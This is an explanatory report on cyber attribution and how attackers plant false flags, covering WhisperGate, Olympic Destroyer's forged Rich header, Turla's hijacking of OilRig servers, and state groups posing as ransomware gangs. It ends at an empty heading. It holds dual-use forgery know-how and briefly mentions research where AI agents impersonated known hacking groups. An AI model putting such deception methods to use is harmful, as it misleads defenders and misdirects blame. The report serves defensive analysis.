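# Actor-specific cyber defences and attackers who imitate someone else

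## How attacks are attributed and what imitation does to a defence

Cyber attribution is a judgement, given with a stated degree of confidence, about who carried out an attack on a computer system. Analysts in governments and security companies make this judgement by comparing what an intruder left behind with what they know of earlier intrusions. They call the people, groups and state units they track threat actors, and use the term advanced persistent threat (APT) for organised, often state-sponsored groups that work inside a victim's network over long periods. Each company chooses its own names, so one group can have several. For example, CrowdStrike uses the name Fancy Bear for the Russian military intelligence group that Mandiant calls APT28 and Kaspersky calls Sofacy.

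Once a group's habits are documented, a defender can set alarms for that group's tools and prepare a response to its usual next move. This works as long as no other group has the same habits. However, much of the documentation is public, and another attacker can use it to copy them.

### One intrusion, from trace to name

On 13 January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers struck Ukrainian government systems with malware that analysts named WhisperGate. They also replaced pages on government websites with a notice in Ukrainian, Russian and Polish. It said that citizens' data was now public and that they should "be afraid and expect the worst", as The Moscow Times (2024) quoted it from the later US charges. The malware looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but its makers built it to destroy the data. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov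 and Carlsson, 2025) follows the search for the culprit from the first traces to an indictment.

Some kinds of evidence in such a case are much easier to forge than others. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (Rani, Saha and Shukla, 2024) grades each kind by how well it resists manipulation. The table lists these grades beside the WhisperGate evidence.

| Evidence | What investigators look for | In the WhisperGate case | Resistance to forgery, per Rani and colleagues |
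|---|---|---|---|
| Files and infrastructure | File fingerprints, network addresses, servers | Malware hosted on the chat service Discord | Low |
| Malware code | Reused or unusual code, known malware families | Resemblance to the earlier data-destroying malware NotPetya; a known backdoor, SaintBot, at one set of links | High |
| Working methods | How the attackers enter, move and do damage | Destruction dressed up as extortion, plus defaced websites | High |
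| Targets | Who the victims are and who gains | Ukrainian government agencies | High |
| Timing | Working hours; political events | One month before the invasion | Low for working hours, medium for politics |
| Language | Idiom, errors, comments in code | Text in three languages | Medium |
| Claims of responsibility | Posts, notes, public boasts | A pose as Polish hackers | Low |

The attackers' attempt to pass as Polish had little success with specialists. The companies that studied the attack all tied it to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, but disagreed about which part of the GRU was responsible. CrowdStrike thought the malware resembled NotPetya, the work of a GRU unit known as Sandworm. ESET attributed the attack to Sandworm with "varying degrees of confidence", and Adamov and Carlsson had reached the same view in earlier research, based on similar methods. Microsoft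 gave the attackers a provisional label, DEV-0586, and waited. Ukraine, Britain and the United States blamed the GRU in 2022 but gave no further details, according to The Record.

In 2023, after a year's investigation, Microsoft named DEV-0586 as a distinct actor, Cadet Blizzard, which CrowdStrike calls Ember Bear. The evidence linking WhisperGate to that group included a February 2022 attack on Ukraine's energy sector, which had also used Discord to deliver its files, and SaintBot, which Ember Bear was known to use. In September 2024 the US Justice Department announced charges against five officers of GRU Unit 29155 and one civilian. Several capable analysts had therefore named the wrong unit because two units of the same service looked alike, and as far as the record shows nobody had set out to frame Sandworm.

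### Comparing a case with past cases

The working methods in the table are called tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, distinguishes the three in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A tactic is the attacker's reason for an action, a technique is how the attacker achieves it, and a procedure is the specific way one attacker carried out the technique. For example, an attacker's tactic may be to obtain passwords, the technique to extract them from a computer's stored credentials, and the procedure to do so with a particular script.

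MITRE collects all this in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques and the groups reported to use them, compiled mainly from published reports. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 edition covers 182 groups and 971 pieces of software, and its section on enterprise networks lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The catalogue gives analysts a common vocabulary for comparing cases, but by itself it is a poor tool for naming culprits. Its makers, Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), advise in *MITRE ATT&CK* against attributing activity from techniques alone, because many groups use the same ones. Different groups also use the same tools. APT29, which works for Russia, and Kimsuky, reportedly backed by a different state, both use the remote administration program PsExec.

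Some firms have written rules against naming an attacker too quickly. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, first groups related events, normally at least two, into an "activity cluster". Two banks receiving the same malicious file could form one. It then watches the cluster for at least six months before treating it as the work of a single unnamed group. To name the group, it requires several pieces of evidence on each of the four corners of the Diamond Model, a standard scheme for analysing intrusions: the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims.

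Unit 42 also scores each item of evidence for the reliability of its source (A to F) and for its own credibility (1 to 6). An IP address, the numerical address of a machine on the internet, starts with a credibility score of 4, "doubtfully true", because it can host unrelated services and change hands quickly. An analyst can rate it as more credible if, for example, the address is written into the malware itself. Attribution can take years. Unit 42 published its discovery of the Bookworm malware in 2015 and completed the link to a group it calls Stately Taurus in 2025. Analysts are also supposed to ask whether the victims seem to have been chosen to implicate someone else.

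### How sure is sure

An attribution comes with a confidence level. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) defines three. High confidence means that investigators believe beyond a reasonable doubt, and without a viable alternative, that the accused party was responsible. Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing but leaves room for alternatives. Low confidence means that the evidence points to someone but has significant gaps. *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, by the security company Sophos, adds the potential for deception to all three definitions. High confidence requires a low potential for deception, and a high potential for deception goes with low confidence. A credible suspicion of forgery therefore lowers confidence in an attribution even if the other evidence stays the same.

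People often confuse confidence with likelihood. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for US intelligence agencies, defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 per cent and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 per cent. Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgement is. An analyst may think it likely that a group was responsible but have little confidence in that judgement because it rests on one source. The rules forbid stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

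The weight of an attribution also depends on who makes it. The Congressional Research Service ranks a court's finding of guilt highest, then a grand jury indictment, then an official statement. Security companies rank below governments, partly because they usually cannot see classified material such as intercepted communications. The 2024 indictment is therefore the strongest public statement on WhisperGate, though a conviction would carry more weight. Officials can express more confidence than their own scale allows. Rob Joyce, speaking as cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, told a conference that a White House attribution means "100 percent" confidence, according to SC Media, but the highest figure in ODNI's table is 99 percent.

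### Why tune a defence to one actor

Defenders would struggle to ignore names and simply block whatever looks harmful, because much of what intruders do looks ordinary. Strom and colleagues give the example of a standard Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Intruders run it to learn where they are, and support staff run it to fix connections. An alarm on every use would overwhelm the people who have to answer it. An alarm that goes off only when the command appears together with one group's preferred tool and usual way in would sound far less often, and there would be more reason to investigate each time.

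Defenders also use an attacker's name to decide what to prepare for. They can use ATT&CK to profile one group, rehearse its attacks against their own network and close the gaps they find. MITRE calls this rehearsal adversary emulation. It is authorised imitation of another party's methods, based on public records. Unit 42 warns that a wrong name can lead its readers to put their effort into the wrong security controls. Governments want the name so they can hold attackers accountable. Kuehn (2023) calls high-confidence attribution by a state a precondition for doing so through indictments or sanctions.

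### Hiding and imitation

Attackers can undermine attribution by hiding or by imitating someone else. An attacker that hides removes its own signature, the set of traits that analysts treat as typical of it, which leaves investigators short of evidence. It may route its traffic through anonymising networks, use common tools, or delete its logs. An attacker that imitates adds the signature of a specific other actor, so that the evidence points to the wrong party. A false flag is the broader term for planted evidence or an assumed identity that puts the blame on someone else. The attackers behind Olympic Destroyer, the malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Games, planted false flags in its code.

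A careful imitator usually has to hide its own habits, since they would contradict the borrowed ones. Many attackers hide without imitating anyone. In *VB2016 paper*, which introduces research by two Kaspersky Lab analysts, Grooten (2016) writes that advanced attackers try hard to conceal who they are and in several cases even plant false flags.

Similar methods alone do not prove that one attacker is impersonating another. TechTarget's *Case study* quotes the security researcher Jon DiMaggio on ransomware gangs that use state groups' published techniques because they work. An investigator who finds a state group's methods in a bank robbery may be looking at that group, an attacker trying to frame it, or a criminal who copied its published techniques.

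How often states resort to imitation is disputed. Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of Mandiant, argued at the same conference as Joyce that states hold back because none of them wants everybody doing it, and called this "one of the last rules of the playground". WhisperGate does not easily fit that view. Adamov and Carlsson cite reporting by the investigative outlet The Insider that Unit 29155's hackers, organised in 2012, had used false flags in disinformation campaigns. The difficulty of imitation is also changing. Rani and colleagues gave TTPs their highest grade because an attacker could hardly fake them without changing how it operates. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), however, researchers set up AI agents to act as five known groups and concluded that this undermines attribution by TTPs.

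### Three ways a tuned defence fails

In a hypothetical case, group A has broken into an electricity company twice. Both times it came in through a contractor's account, installed the same remote-control program and copied the customer records. The company now has an alarm that fires when those signs appear together. Its staff are trained to respond by locking the contractor accounts, disconnecting the customer database and sending the government a file that names A as the attacker.

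Suppose A comes back, this time using an employee's stolen password and a different program. The alarm does not go off, and A steals the records. A avoided detection by changing two habits, without having to imitate anyone else.

Suppose that Group B wants to switch off the power. It reads the published reports on A, enters through a contractor's account and installs A's program. The alarm fires, the staff rush to protect the customer records, and B carries on towards the control systems, which nobody is watching. The government opens the file and sanctions A. The alarm worked correctly, because the signs it was built to find were there. The mistake was to conclude from those signs that A was there. Without the alarm, the company might have kept an open mind about where the intruder was heading.

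Suppose finally that B's trick becomes public. A year later A returns in its old style, the alarm fires, and the company names A correctly. A's government replies that someone has framed it again. B's earlier forgery makes this believable, and allies who would have joined in sanctions hesitate. The Cipher Brief suggests that some attackers use false flags to weaken public trust in attribution, and with it the will to respond, though they may not expect to fool intelligence services, which have other sources.

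Changing how many signs trigger the alarm reduces one problem but worsens the other. If the alarm fires on any two of A's three signs, A finds it harder to avoid detection, but B can set it off by copying only two. If it requires ten signs, B has to learn more about A to imitate it, but A can escape detection by dropping one. To reduce both problems, a defender needs evidence that A cannot easily remove and B cannot easily acquire.

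### Having to name someone

Many researchers now make the comparison with a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases. An actor-specific classifier decides only whether a sample comes from A. Other classifiers choose from a list of groups, and most of these must always choose one. Adamov and Carlsson gave the WhisperGate evidence to eight classifiers trained on ten groups. Five put Sandworm first and three put Ember Bear first. Each classifier divided 100 per cent among the ten groups, so none could attribute the attack to anyone else. Given the same evidence and asked for the five most likely attackers, ChatGPT put Sandworm first at 80 per cent and gave five percentages that added up to 330.

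A method that must choose from a list of known attackers will be wrong whenever the real attacker is not on the list. Researchers call a sample from such an attacker out of scope. Rani and colleagues compared twenty automated methods and found only one that could recognise an unknown group. Newer work such as *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (2026) addresses this problem for malware.

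One remedy is to let the classifier abstain. Its designers set a minimum score, and if no group reaches it, the classifier returns no name. Suppose the electricity company's software can recognise groups A, C and D, and a newcomer breaks in. If the classifier must answer, it returns whichever of the three is nearest, perhaps C, and the staff start the drill for C. If it can abstain, it returns no name, and the staff investigate from the beginning. But it will sometimes also abstain when the attacker is A, if A has left few traces.

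Abstention helps much less against Group B because it depends on the evidence being weak, and B has worked to make the evidence for Group A look strong.

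## Forged traces inside malware: the Olympic Destroyer case

In the invented electricity company case, group B fooled an alarm by copying group A's methods. An imitator can also forge evidence inside a program file, where analysts look for details that the author left by accident. Olympic Destroyer is an unusually well-documented example. Several companies publicly analysed the same files and disagreed about the culprit until one of them proved that the most convincing piece of evidence was fake.

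### What a program file gives away

When a developer turns source code into a finished program, details about the developer and the computer often end up in the file. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade (2016), in *Wave your false flags!*, describe how investigators use them. (Theirs is the Kaspersky Lab research that Grooten introduced.)

Strings, the readable text in a file, can reveal the author's native language or their mistakes in English. Analysts especially value a debug path, a record of the folders where the developer kept the project, because it often contains a user name and sometimes the internal name of a tool or campaign. The file also stores the time when the developer compiled it from source code into a program. With enough related files, analysts can use these times to chart the developers' working day and estimate their time zone. Reused code is another lead, since developers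 tend to keep functions that have worked for them.

An attacker can plant any of these. Changing a compile time means changing one number, and planting a string means typing it. Copying a function takes a sample of the other group's malware or a good published description. Many such descriptions exist, and Kaspersky's blog summary, *Wave your false flags!*, warns that attackers read the industry's reports to learn about other groups and about researchers' methods.

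Some planted traces confuse investigators without implicating anyone in particular. The spying tools of Cloud Atlas, a group that is probably Eastern European, contained Arabic text in the BlackBerry version, Hindi characters in the Android version and the phrase "God_Save_The_Queen". No single country fits all of these clues. The developers may have planted the strings, or they may have borrowed code from several places.

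The makers of Duqu 2.0, a spying platform found on Kaspersky's own network in 2015, planted a false clue in one version of a component. It was the string "ugly.gorilla", the alias of Wang Dong, one of five Chinese military officers whom a US grand jury had indicted in 2014. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade dismissed Wang's group as the culprit because parts of the platform shared their structure with the original Duqu of 2011, whose source code the group would have needed. They thought the ruse might fool a response team that only searched for the string on Google.

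In a third case, in 2015, an unidentified actor called TigerMilk attacked Peruvian institutions with malware that carried a stolen digital certificate, a credential used to verify a program's origin. Such a certificate is much harder to obtain than a nickname, and the makers of Stuxnet, the sabotage program discovered in 2010, had used the same one. It had expired in June 2010, long before TigerMilk compiled its files, so it no longer helped them get past Windows' security controls. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade could think of no purpose for it except to cast blame on the Stuxnet team, and they could not explain how TigerMilk got it.

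### The attack on the opening ceremony

On 9 February 2018, around the start of the opening ceremony in Pyeongchang, South Korea, the Games' Wi-Fi, display monitors and website went down, and visitors could not print their tickets. Longreads' *Olympic Destroyer* (2019), which introduces an account by the journalist Andy Greenberg, reports that the official app also failed. Engineers spent two hours trying to rebuild the domain controllers, the servers that decide who may log in to a network, but repeatedly found them crippled. The organisers restored their systems within several hours, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law.

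The attackers also struck a ski resort hotel, according to Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*. A couple of hours before the ceremony, they released the malware from the server that ran the ski gates and lifts, disabling both.

Olympic Destroyer is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. On each computer it collected passwords from web browsers and from Windows, wrote them into a new copy of itself and used them to log in to neighbouring machines. It also launched a wiper, a component that destroys data, which spent an hour erasing files on shared network drives. The wiper then deleted backups and event logs, disabled the computer's services and shut it down. The worm did not erase its own files, which Kaspersky took as a sign that its makers wanted researchers to find the files.

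### Three countries in one worm

Cisco's security research team, Talos, described the malware on 12 February and noted similarities to NotPetya and BadRabbit, two destructive programs that Britain attributed to the GRU during 2018. On the same day Intezer, an Israeli company that specialises in detecting reused code, reported links to China. It told SecurityWeek that it had found many small code fragments "uniquely linked" to the Chinese groups APT3, APT10 and APT12.

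Recorded Future published *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) two days later. The company found minor but consistent similarities to malware used by Lazarus, a group that works for North Korea. It declined to name a culprit and suggested that such a mixture of overlaps might be a false flag meant to confuse researchers.

Others were less careful. Microsoft's security team said the worm used EternalRomance, a leaked American hacking tool that had also been used in NotPetya, but withdrew the statement a couple of days later. Some news outlets suggested Fancy Bear was responsible, because CrowdStrike had seen that group stealing passwords in the sports world a few months earlier. CrowdStrike's own head of intelligence said no evidence connected Fancy Bear to the Olympic attack.

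Later in February, Talos reviewed the signs one by one. *Who wasn't responsible for Olympic Destroyer*, by Talos analysts Rascagnères and Mercer (2018), repeated and extended the review that October. The table summarises the review.

| Sign in the malware | Apparent culprit | Why it was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Password-stealing code, 18.5 per cent of it shared with a tool of APT3 | China | APT3's tool derives from Mimikatz, which anyone can download |
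| A function for generating encryption keys that Intezer knew only from APT10 | China | Talos found no innocent source and left it open as a possible slip |
| A check for a file called evtchk.txt, close to file names from a theft at a bank in Bangladesh | North Korea | A security company had published the names |
| A routine that wipes only the first 4,096 bytes of large files, as a Lazarus wiper does | North Korea | A security company had published the routine |
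| Spreading through stolen passwords and ordinary Windows administration tools, as NotPetya did | Russia | The tools are legitimate and widely used |
| Data structures from EternalBlue, another leaked American tool, which the worm loads but never uses | Russia | The code is public, and the structures may be left over from an abandoned feature |

Every sign except the key-generating function was available from a public source. That function looked like the strongest lead pointing to China, but a claim that only APT10 had ever used it could be no more reliable than the collection of files Intezer had searched.

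### The perfect match

Kaspersky had meanwhile run the wiper through its own system for finding similar malware. The system found a 100 per cent match with known Lazarus components and no overlap with any other clean or malicious file in Kaspersky's records. The match was based on the Rich header.

Microsoft's Visual Studio, a standard kit for writing Windows programs, uses a tool called a linker to join a program's separately compiled pieces into one file. The linker also writes a small block of data near the start of the file. Microsoft has never documented this block, but outsiders have worked out its format, according to Kaspersky's *The devil’s in the Rich header*. Each entry identifies a tool used to build the program, its version, and the number of items the tool contributed. For example, if a developer wrote a program in three C++ source files, the entry for the C++ compiler has a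 count of three. The block ends with the word "Rich" and a checksum, a number that is also the key used to lightly scramble the rest of the block.

The entries depend on the developer's tools and the makeup of the project, so their combination can be distinctive. The wiper's header was identical to one in malware from Bluenoroff, a branch of Lazarus that robs banks. If the header was genuine, the same build environment had produced both programs. Their wiping routines also looked alike, so the two findings seemed to support each other.

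Kaspersky's accounts of its own reaction differ. The technical post dates the discovery to 13 February and describes it as too good to be true from the beginning. The press release, *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), says the researchers reached a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible and then revisited it.

Their doubts came from evidence outside the header. Both Lazarus and the makers of Olympic Destroyer protected parts of their malware with a password. Lazarus used passwords of more than 30 characters and never stored them in the malware. Olympic Destroyer's password was "123", and the worm had to carry it because it spread with nobody there to type it in. A password stored in the malware protects very little, and Kaspersky thought Lazarus was unlikely to have used one that way. The motive also looked wrong, because the sister of North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, attended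 the opening ceremony.

### How the header gave itself away

The analysts then checked the header against the program it was supposed to describe.

1. They decoded the entries. These described a program in three C++ source files, built with Visual Studio 6, a version from the late 1990s, with some newer libraries added. That description fitted the Bluenoroff file perfectly.
2. They looked for signs of the wiper's age. Its code referred to a Windows component, mscoree.dll, that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out.
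3. They built programs with different versions of Visual Studio and compared the results with the wiper. Its startup routine, the standard code that runs before the developer's own, came only from Visual Studio 2010.
4. They reconstructed the wiper's source code and compiled it with Visual Studio 2010. The result was almost identical to the wiper, but had a completely different Rich header.

The wiper's header therefore listed pieces the file did not contain and omitted the tools that had produced it. A standard linker could not have written this header, which someone had copied from Bluenoroff's malware.

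Rascagnères and Mercer confirmed that the two headers were identical, down to the checksum. They attributed the tools listed in the header to Visual Studio 2003 instead of Visual Studio 6, but they agreed that the wiper was built with Visual Studio 2010 and that its author had pasted the header in.

Another copy of the wiper strengthened the case. Someone in France uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, at 13:46 on the day of the attack, under the name olymp.exe. Its compile time was 10:42:19 GMT that morning, after the attack on the ski hotels had begun. This version did not wait an hour before shutting down the computer, and its Rich header appeared genuine. Kaspersky inferred that the attackers wanted faster results, rebuilt the wiper in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header. The French copy also makes a quirk of the developers' equipment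 an unlikely cause of the mismatch, because the same project could evidently produce a normal header.

Igor Soumenkov, the Kaspersky researcher who noticed the mismatch, said that his team had "100% confidence this is not Lazarus Group", according to Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* (2018). The header alone does not justify that confidence. It proves that somebody copied a piece of Lazarus malware, but Lazarus could in principle have done this itself, expecting to be cleared when the forgery was discovered. Kaspersky's longer report finds this unlikely because the plan would have depended on researchers exposing the fake, which an attacker can hardly predict. Lazarus also lacked a motive, and the attackers' other methods did not resemble its own.

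### The case against relying on software alone

Talos argued that the evidence was contradictory and could not support a clear attribution without help from traditional intelligence work. It said analysts should question any attribution based only on software evidence. Groups share code, take it from public sources and sometimes plant it, and a file looks much the same in each case. Talos also worried that a guilty government could deny an accusation by citing a security company that had mistakenly blamed someone else in good faith.

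The argument is strong against matching code. But Kaspersky used software evidence to disprove the strongest link to Lazarus, so such evidence can at least eliminate a lead. Studying the files helped much less in finding the real attackers. Kaspersky noticed that they had used the privacy service NordVPN and the hosting company MonoVM. Both accept bitcoin, and Fancy Bear had used both before. Kaspersky rightly refused to name Fancy Bear on that basis, since any customer can buy the same services.

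### What governments made public

In late February 2018 the Washington Post reported that anonymous US officials blamed the GRU for the attack. The officials said the attackers had posed as North Koreans, partly by using North Korean internet addresses. Kaspersky objected that such reports contained nothing anyone could verify.

In October 2020, a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of GRU Unit 74455, known as Sandworm. The indictment (US Department of Justice, 2020) says that two of them, Yuriy Andrienko and Petr Pliskin, developed parts of both NotPetya and Olympic Destroyer. It gives as a motive the doping scandal that led the International Olympic Committee to bar Russian athletes from competing under their own flag. The committee announced that ban on 5 December 2017, but the indictment dates the first phishing preparations to early November. The attackers therefore started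 work before the ban, when the dispute over doping was already years old.

The indictment alleges that the conspirators analysed Lazarus's malware samples, system tools and wipers in the months before the attack to mimic them. It also alleges that shortly after launching the malware, they logged in to a server in Moscow to look for news of its effects.

According to the indictment, the attackers launched the wiper inside an Olympic IT supplier's network at about 7:42 p.m. Korean time. This matches the compile time of the copy from France, 10:42:19 GMT, which is 7:42:19 p.m. in Korea. Kaspersky had published that compile time more than two years before the indictment, with the caution that it might be false. A forger can change a compile time in seconds, but this one now has support from a source that does not depend on the file.

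Still, the public mostly has a detailed account of what the officers did, without the underlying evidence. An indictment states what prosecutors believe they can prove, and the accompanying announcement, the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020), says that the charges are merely accusations. In it, the department thanks Google, Cisco, Facebook, Twitter and Britain's intelligence services, among others, which suggests that investigators drew on far more than malware samples.

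On the day the charges became public, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre assessed "with high confidence" that the unit was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible. American rules on analytic writing would not allow a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The statement says that the unit tried to disguise itself as both North Korean and Chinese hackers. It does not say which Chinese traces were deliberate, so the key-generating function may have been planted or innocently borrowed.

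Some independent public evidence fits the official account. Kaspersky's *Olympic Destroyer returns* describes later activity by the same attackers against organisations that protect people from chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The indictment accuses Unit 74455 of targeting the international chemical weapons watchdog and a British defence laboratory in April 2018, while both were investigating the poisoning of a former GRU officer in England. MITRE now lists the malware under Sandworm. Anyone who builds a profile of Sandworm from its samples will therefore be using files that contain a forged trace pointing to Lazarus.

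### Rare, convincing and easy to copy

Kaspersky's system treated the header as strong evidence because no other group's files contained it. That rarity made a coincidental match unlikely, but it did not make the header hard to copy. The attackers needed only a short block of data from a Lazarus sample. Rani and colleagues grade malware code as highly resistant to forgery. That may be fair for a large body of working code, but it is far too generous for a header attached to that code.

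The forgers needed a feature found only in Lazarus's files, because a common one would not have pointed to anyone. An analyst or a classifier would look for the same kind of feature. The forgers took a risk by choosing one that few people checked. Rascagnères and Mercer note that tools for comparing code generally ignore the Rich header, and Vitaly Kamluk of Kaspersky said that, to his team's knowledge, nobody had used this evidence for attribution before. He compared the forgery to a criminal leaving someone else's stolen DNA at a crime scene.

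An alarm tuned to that header would have gone off for the forged wiper and wrongly pointed to Lazarus. On the same day, it would have missed the copy from France, because the same attackers had forgotten to put the header in.

The forgery failed because the header listed tools from one period and the code came from another. Checking for mismatches also works on the older cases. The alias in Duqu 2.0 did not fit the platform's structure, and TigerMilk's certificate had expired before the attackers used it. Forging one feature is usually easy, but making the rest of the program match it can mean rebuilding the program as the other group would have.

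A mismatch found by such a check can have an innocent cause. The unused EternalBlue structures, for example, may only be left over from an abandoned plan. Consistent traces can also be forged. If the attackers had built the whole wiper with Lazarus's old tools, the header would have been accurate, and Kaspersky's only evidence against attributing the wiper to Lazarus would have been the weak password and the missing motive.

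## False names, borrowed servers and espionage dressed as crime

The makers of Olympic Destroyer hid false evidence inside a program, where it had to be consistent with everything else in the file. Most other publicly known false flags needed less programming. Attackers have invented people to take the blame, worked from another group's servers, followed another group's routine and posed as extortionists. Studying the malware settles few of these cases because the deception concerns who was using it.

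### Invented identities

In April 2015 hackers wrecked equipment at TV5Monde, a French television network, and knocked it off the air. A group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate, supposedly linked to the Islamic State, claimed responsibility. According to The Cipher Brief, the deception took only a fake online persona and a misleading statement, and French intelligence soon suspected APT28, the GRU group also known as Fancy Bear. The French press reported these suspicions in June. FireEye, an American security company, pointed out that the Cyber Caliphate's website shared a block of internet addresses with APT28's known servers. The French government did not formally blame the GRU until April 2025.

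The next well-known persona appeared after the attack had been correctly attributed. On 14 June 2016 CrowdStrike announced that two Russian groups had broken into the US Democratic National Committee's computers. A day later a blogger called Guccifer 2.0 claimed to have done it alone. He said he was Romanian, but journalists who wrote to him in Romanian found that his Romanian was poor, and some of the documents he released carried traces of a computer set to Russian. In July 2018 a US grand jury indicted twelve GRU officers. The indictment says that a few hours before Guccifer's first post, someone using a server in Moscow searched for several English phrases that appeared in it. Unit 74455, whose officers prosecutors later charged over Olympic Destroyer, managed that server.

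CrowdStrike had already named Russia by the time Guccifer appeared, but he gave anyone who doubted the company a different story to believe.

Attackers also use foreign languages to support a false identity, but can give themselves away if they don't know the language well. In September 2012 a group using the name of the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Brigades, the armed wing of Hamas, began flooding the websites of American banks with traffic. The comments in its code were in Arabic, but Hank Thomas of Strategic Cyber Ventures told The Cipher Brief that his firm's linguists found some Farsi mixed in, which, with other evidence, led them to Tehran. US prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the attacks in 2016. Lazarus, the North Korean group, put Russian comments in its malware, and native speakers soon noticed the mistakes.

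In *When States Pretend to Be Terrorists or Hacktivists in Cyberspace*, Maurer (2017), then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reserves the term "false flag" for an attacker who pretends to be someone who really exists. On that definition, Guccifer 2.0 does not qualify, and the Cyber Caliphate qualifies only because it used the Islamic State's name. The distinction matters because retaliation against the supposed attacker can hit an innocent party only if that attacker exists. It also matters for the defences in this report, because no company has an alarm tuned to a newly invented persona, which can therefore mislead the public without triggering anything.

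The law does little to discourage false flags. International humanitarian law restricts the use of neutral states' flags and uniforms, but Maurer notes that it applies only in armed conflict, and most cyber operations take place outside one. He thinks many false flags could therefore count as permissible ruses.

### Another group's tools and servers

Turla is a Russian espionage group that has been active since at least 2004, according to CERT-FR (2026), the French government's incident response team. In October 2019 British and American officials revealed that it had been working through an Iranian group, OilRig. Reuters' *Hacking the Hackers* (2019) reported that Turla had used Iranian tools and servers to break into organisations in at least 20 countries over 18 months. *Russian cyberattack unit 'masqueraded' as Iranian hackers, UK says* (2019), a post by the blogger Dissent that quotes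 the Financial Times, put the figure at more than 35 countries. Reuters counted only successful break-ins, which may explain the difference.

IT Pro's *Russian hacking group masquerades as Iranian spy network* reports that the Iranians deployed their tools first. Turla then got into their command-and-control servers, the machines an attacker uses to send instructions to infected computers and collect stolen data. It installed its own software there, used the servers to attack its own targets and copied data from the Iranian operation.

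An investigator at one of the victims could find a real OilRig tool taking orders from a real OilRig server, even though someone outside OilRig was using them. The check that exposed Olympic Destroyer looked for inconsistencies in the evidence. It would have found none here, because nobody had forged anything.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confused the two groups, in the opposite direction. Its advisories of late 2017 and early 2018 described two of the tools, Neuron and Nautilus, as Turla's. In 2019 it said that the tools were Iranian in origin and that their makers almost certainly did not know Turla was using them. Anyone who had added Neuron to a profile of Turla in the meantime would have mistaken OilRig's own attacks with it for Russian ones.

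The British centre and the US National Security Agency needed a two-year investigation to separate Turla's activity from the Iranian group's. It is less clear whether Turla wanted Iran to take the blame. Turla gained ready-made access to victims and a view of what Iranian spies were collecting, and either would have been reason enough even if nobody had been misled. Governments described the result as a masquerade, but the evidence they published shows how Turla did it more clearly than why.

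The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) calls Turla an "intrusion set", meaning a body of tools and methods that analysts see together. It separately names the organisation that used the set, Unit 61240 of the 16th Centre of the FSB, Russia's security service. This distinction allows for the possibility that somebody else could use the same set.

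### Copying documented habits

In January 2025 Knownsec 404, a Chinese security research team, described a group it called GamaCopy. The name refers to Gamaredon, a group that works for Russia and mostly attacks Ukraine. GamaCopy sent Russian-speaking targets self-extracting archives that contained documents about military facilities and installed UltraVNC, a freely available program for controlling a computer remotely. Gamaredon had also used self-extracting archives and UltraVNC.

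Gamaredon seemed an unlikely culprit because it works for Russia and had little reason to attack Russian organisations. The documents were in Russian, while Gamaredon usually writes to its victims in Ukrainian. Knownsec found similarities with Core Werewolf, a group that had been attacking Russian defence and infrastructure organisations since 2021. Core Werewolf is also called PseudoGamaredon, so others had already noticed its resemblance to Gamaredon.

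Knownsec concluded that the group was imitating Gamaredon to confuse observers. The evidence for that intention is weaker than in the Olympic Destroyer case, where someone had copied a block of data that served no purpose except to mislead. Self-extracting archives and UltraVNC are cheap, effective and available to anyone, so a group that wanted a simple way into Russian offices might have chosen them without thinking of Gamaredon.

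Even so, an alarm tuned to Gamaredon's methods would probably have gone off, whatever GamaCopy intended. GamaCopy's target would then have needed to ask why Gamaredon was attacking Russians.

### Spies posing as extortionists

A state group can also pass itself off as a criminal gang. On 24 June 2026 the British security company NCC Group reported that MuddyWater, which is associated with Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security, had posed as the Chaos ransomware gang to hide espionage. Palmer (2026), in *Iran-Linked MuddyWater Poses as Ransomware Gang to Mask Espionage*, reports that the group used extortion notes, negotiation channels and an entry on the site where Chaos names its victims.

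An outsider cannot simply copy the last of these, an entry on somebody else's website. But many gangs sell ransomware as a service, lending their malware and brand to customers, usually for a share of the ransom. A spy who becomes a customer does not need to forge a ransom note, because the note is genuine. NCC Group says that state-backed operations from China, Russia and North Korea have used such services as a front, and that criminals and state groups now share infrastructure and tools. In these cases, the evidence that points to the gang may be accurate but give no indication of why the attack took place.

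Victims who misjudge the attackers' motive respond in the wrong way. A company that believes it faces extortion will try to restore its files and decide whether to pay. If the intruders are spies, it needs to know what they read and whether they are still there. Matt Hull of NCC Group said that some groups hide behind ransomware brands to "obscure attribution and delay response efforts". NCC Group advises defenders to give more weight to the attackers' behaviour and objectives than to individual traces. Objectives are a sensible guide, but behaviour is less reliable, because MuddyWater copied that too, including the negotiation.

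### Jaguar Land Rover

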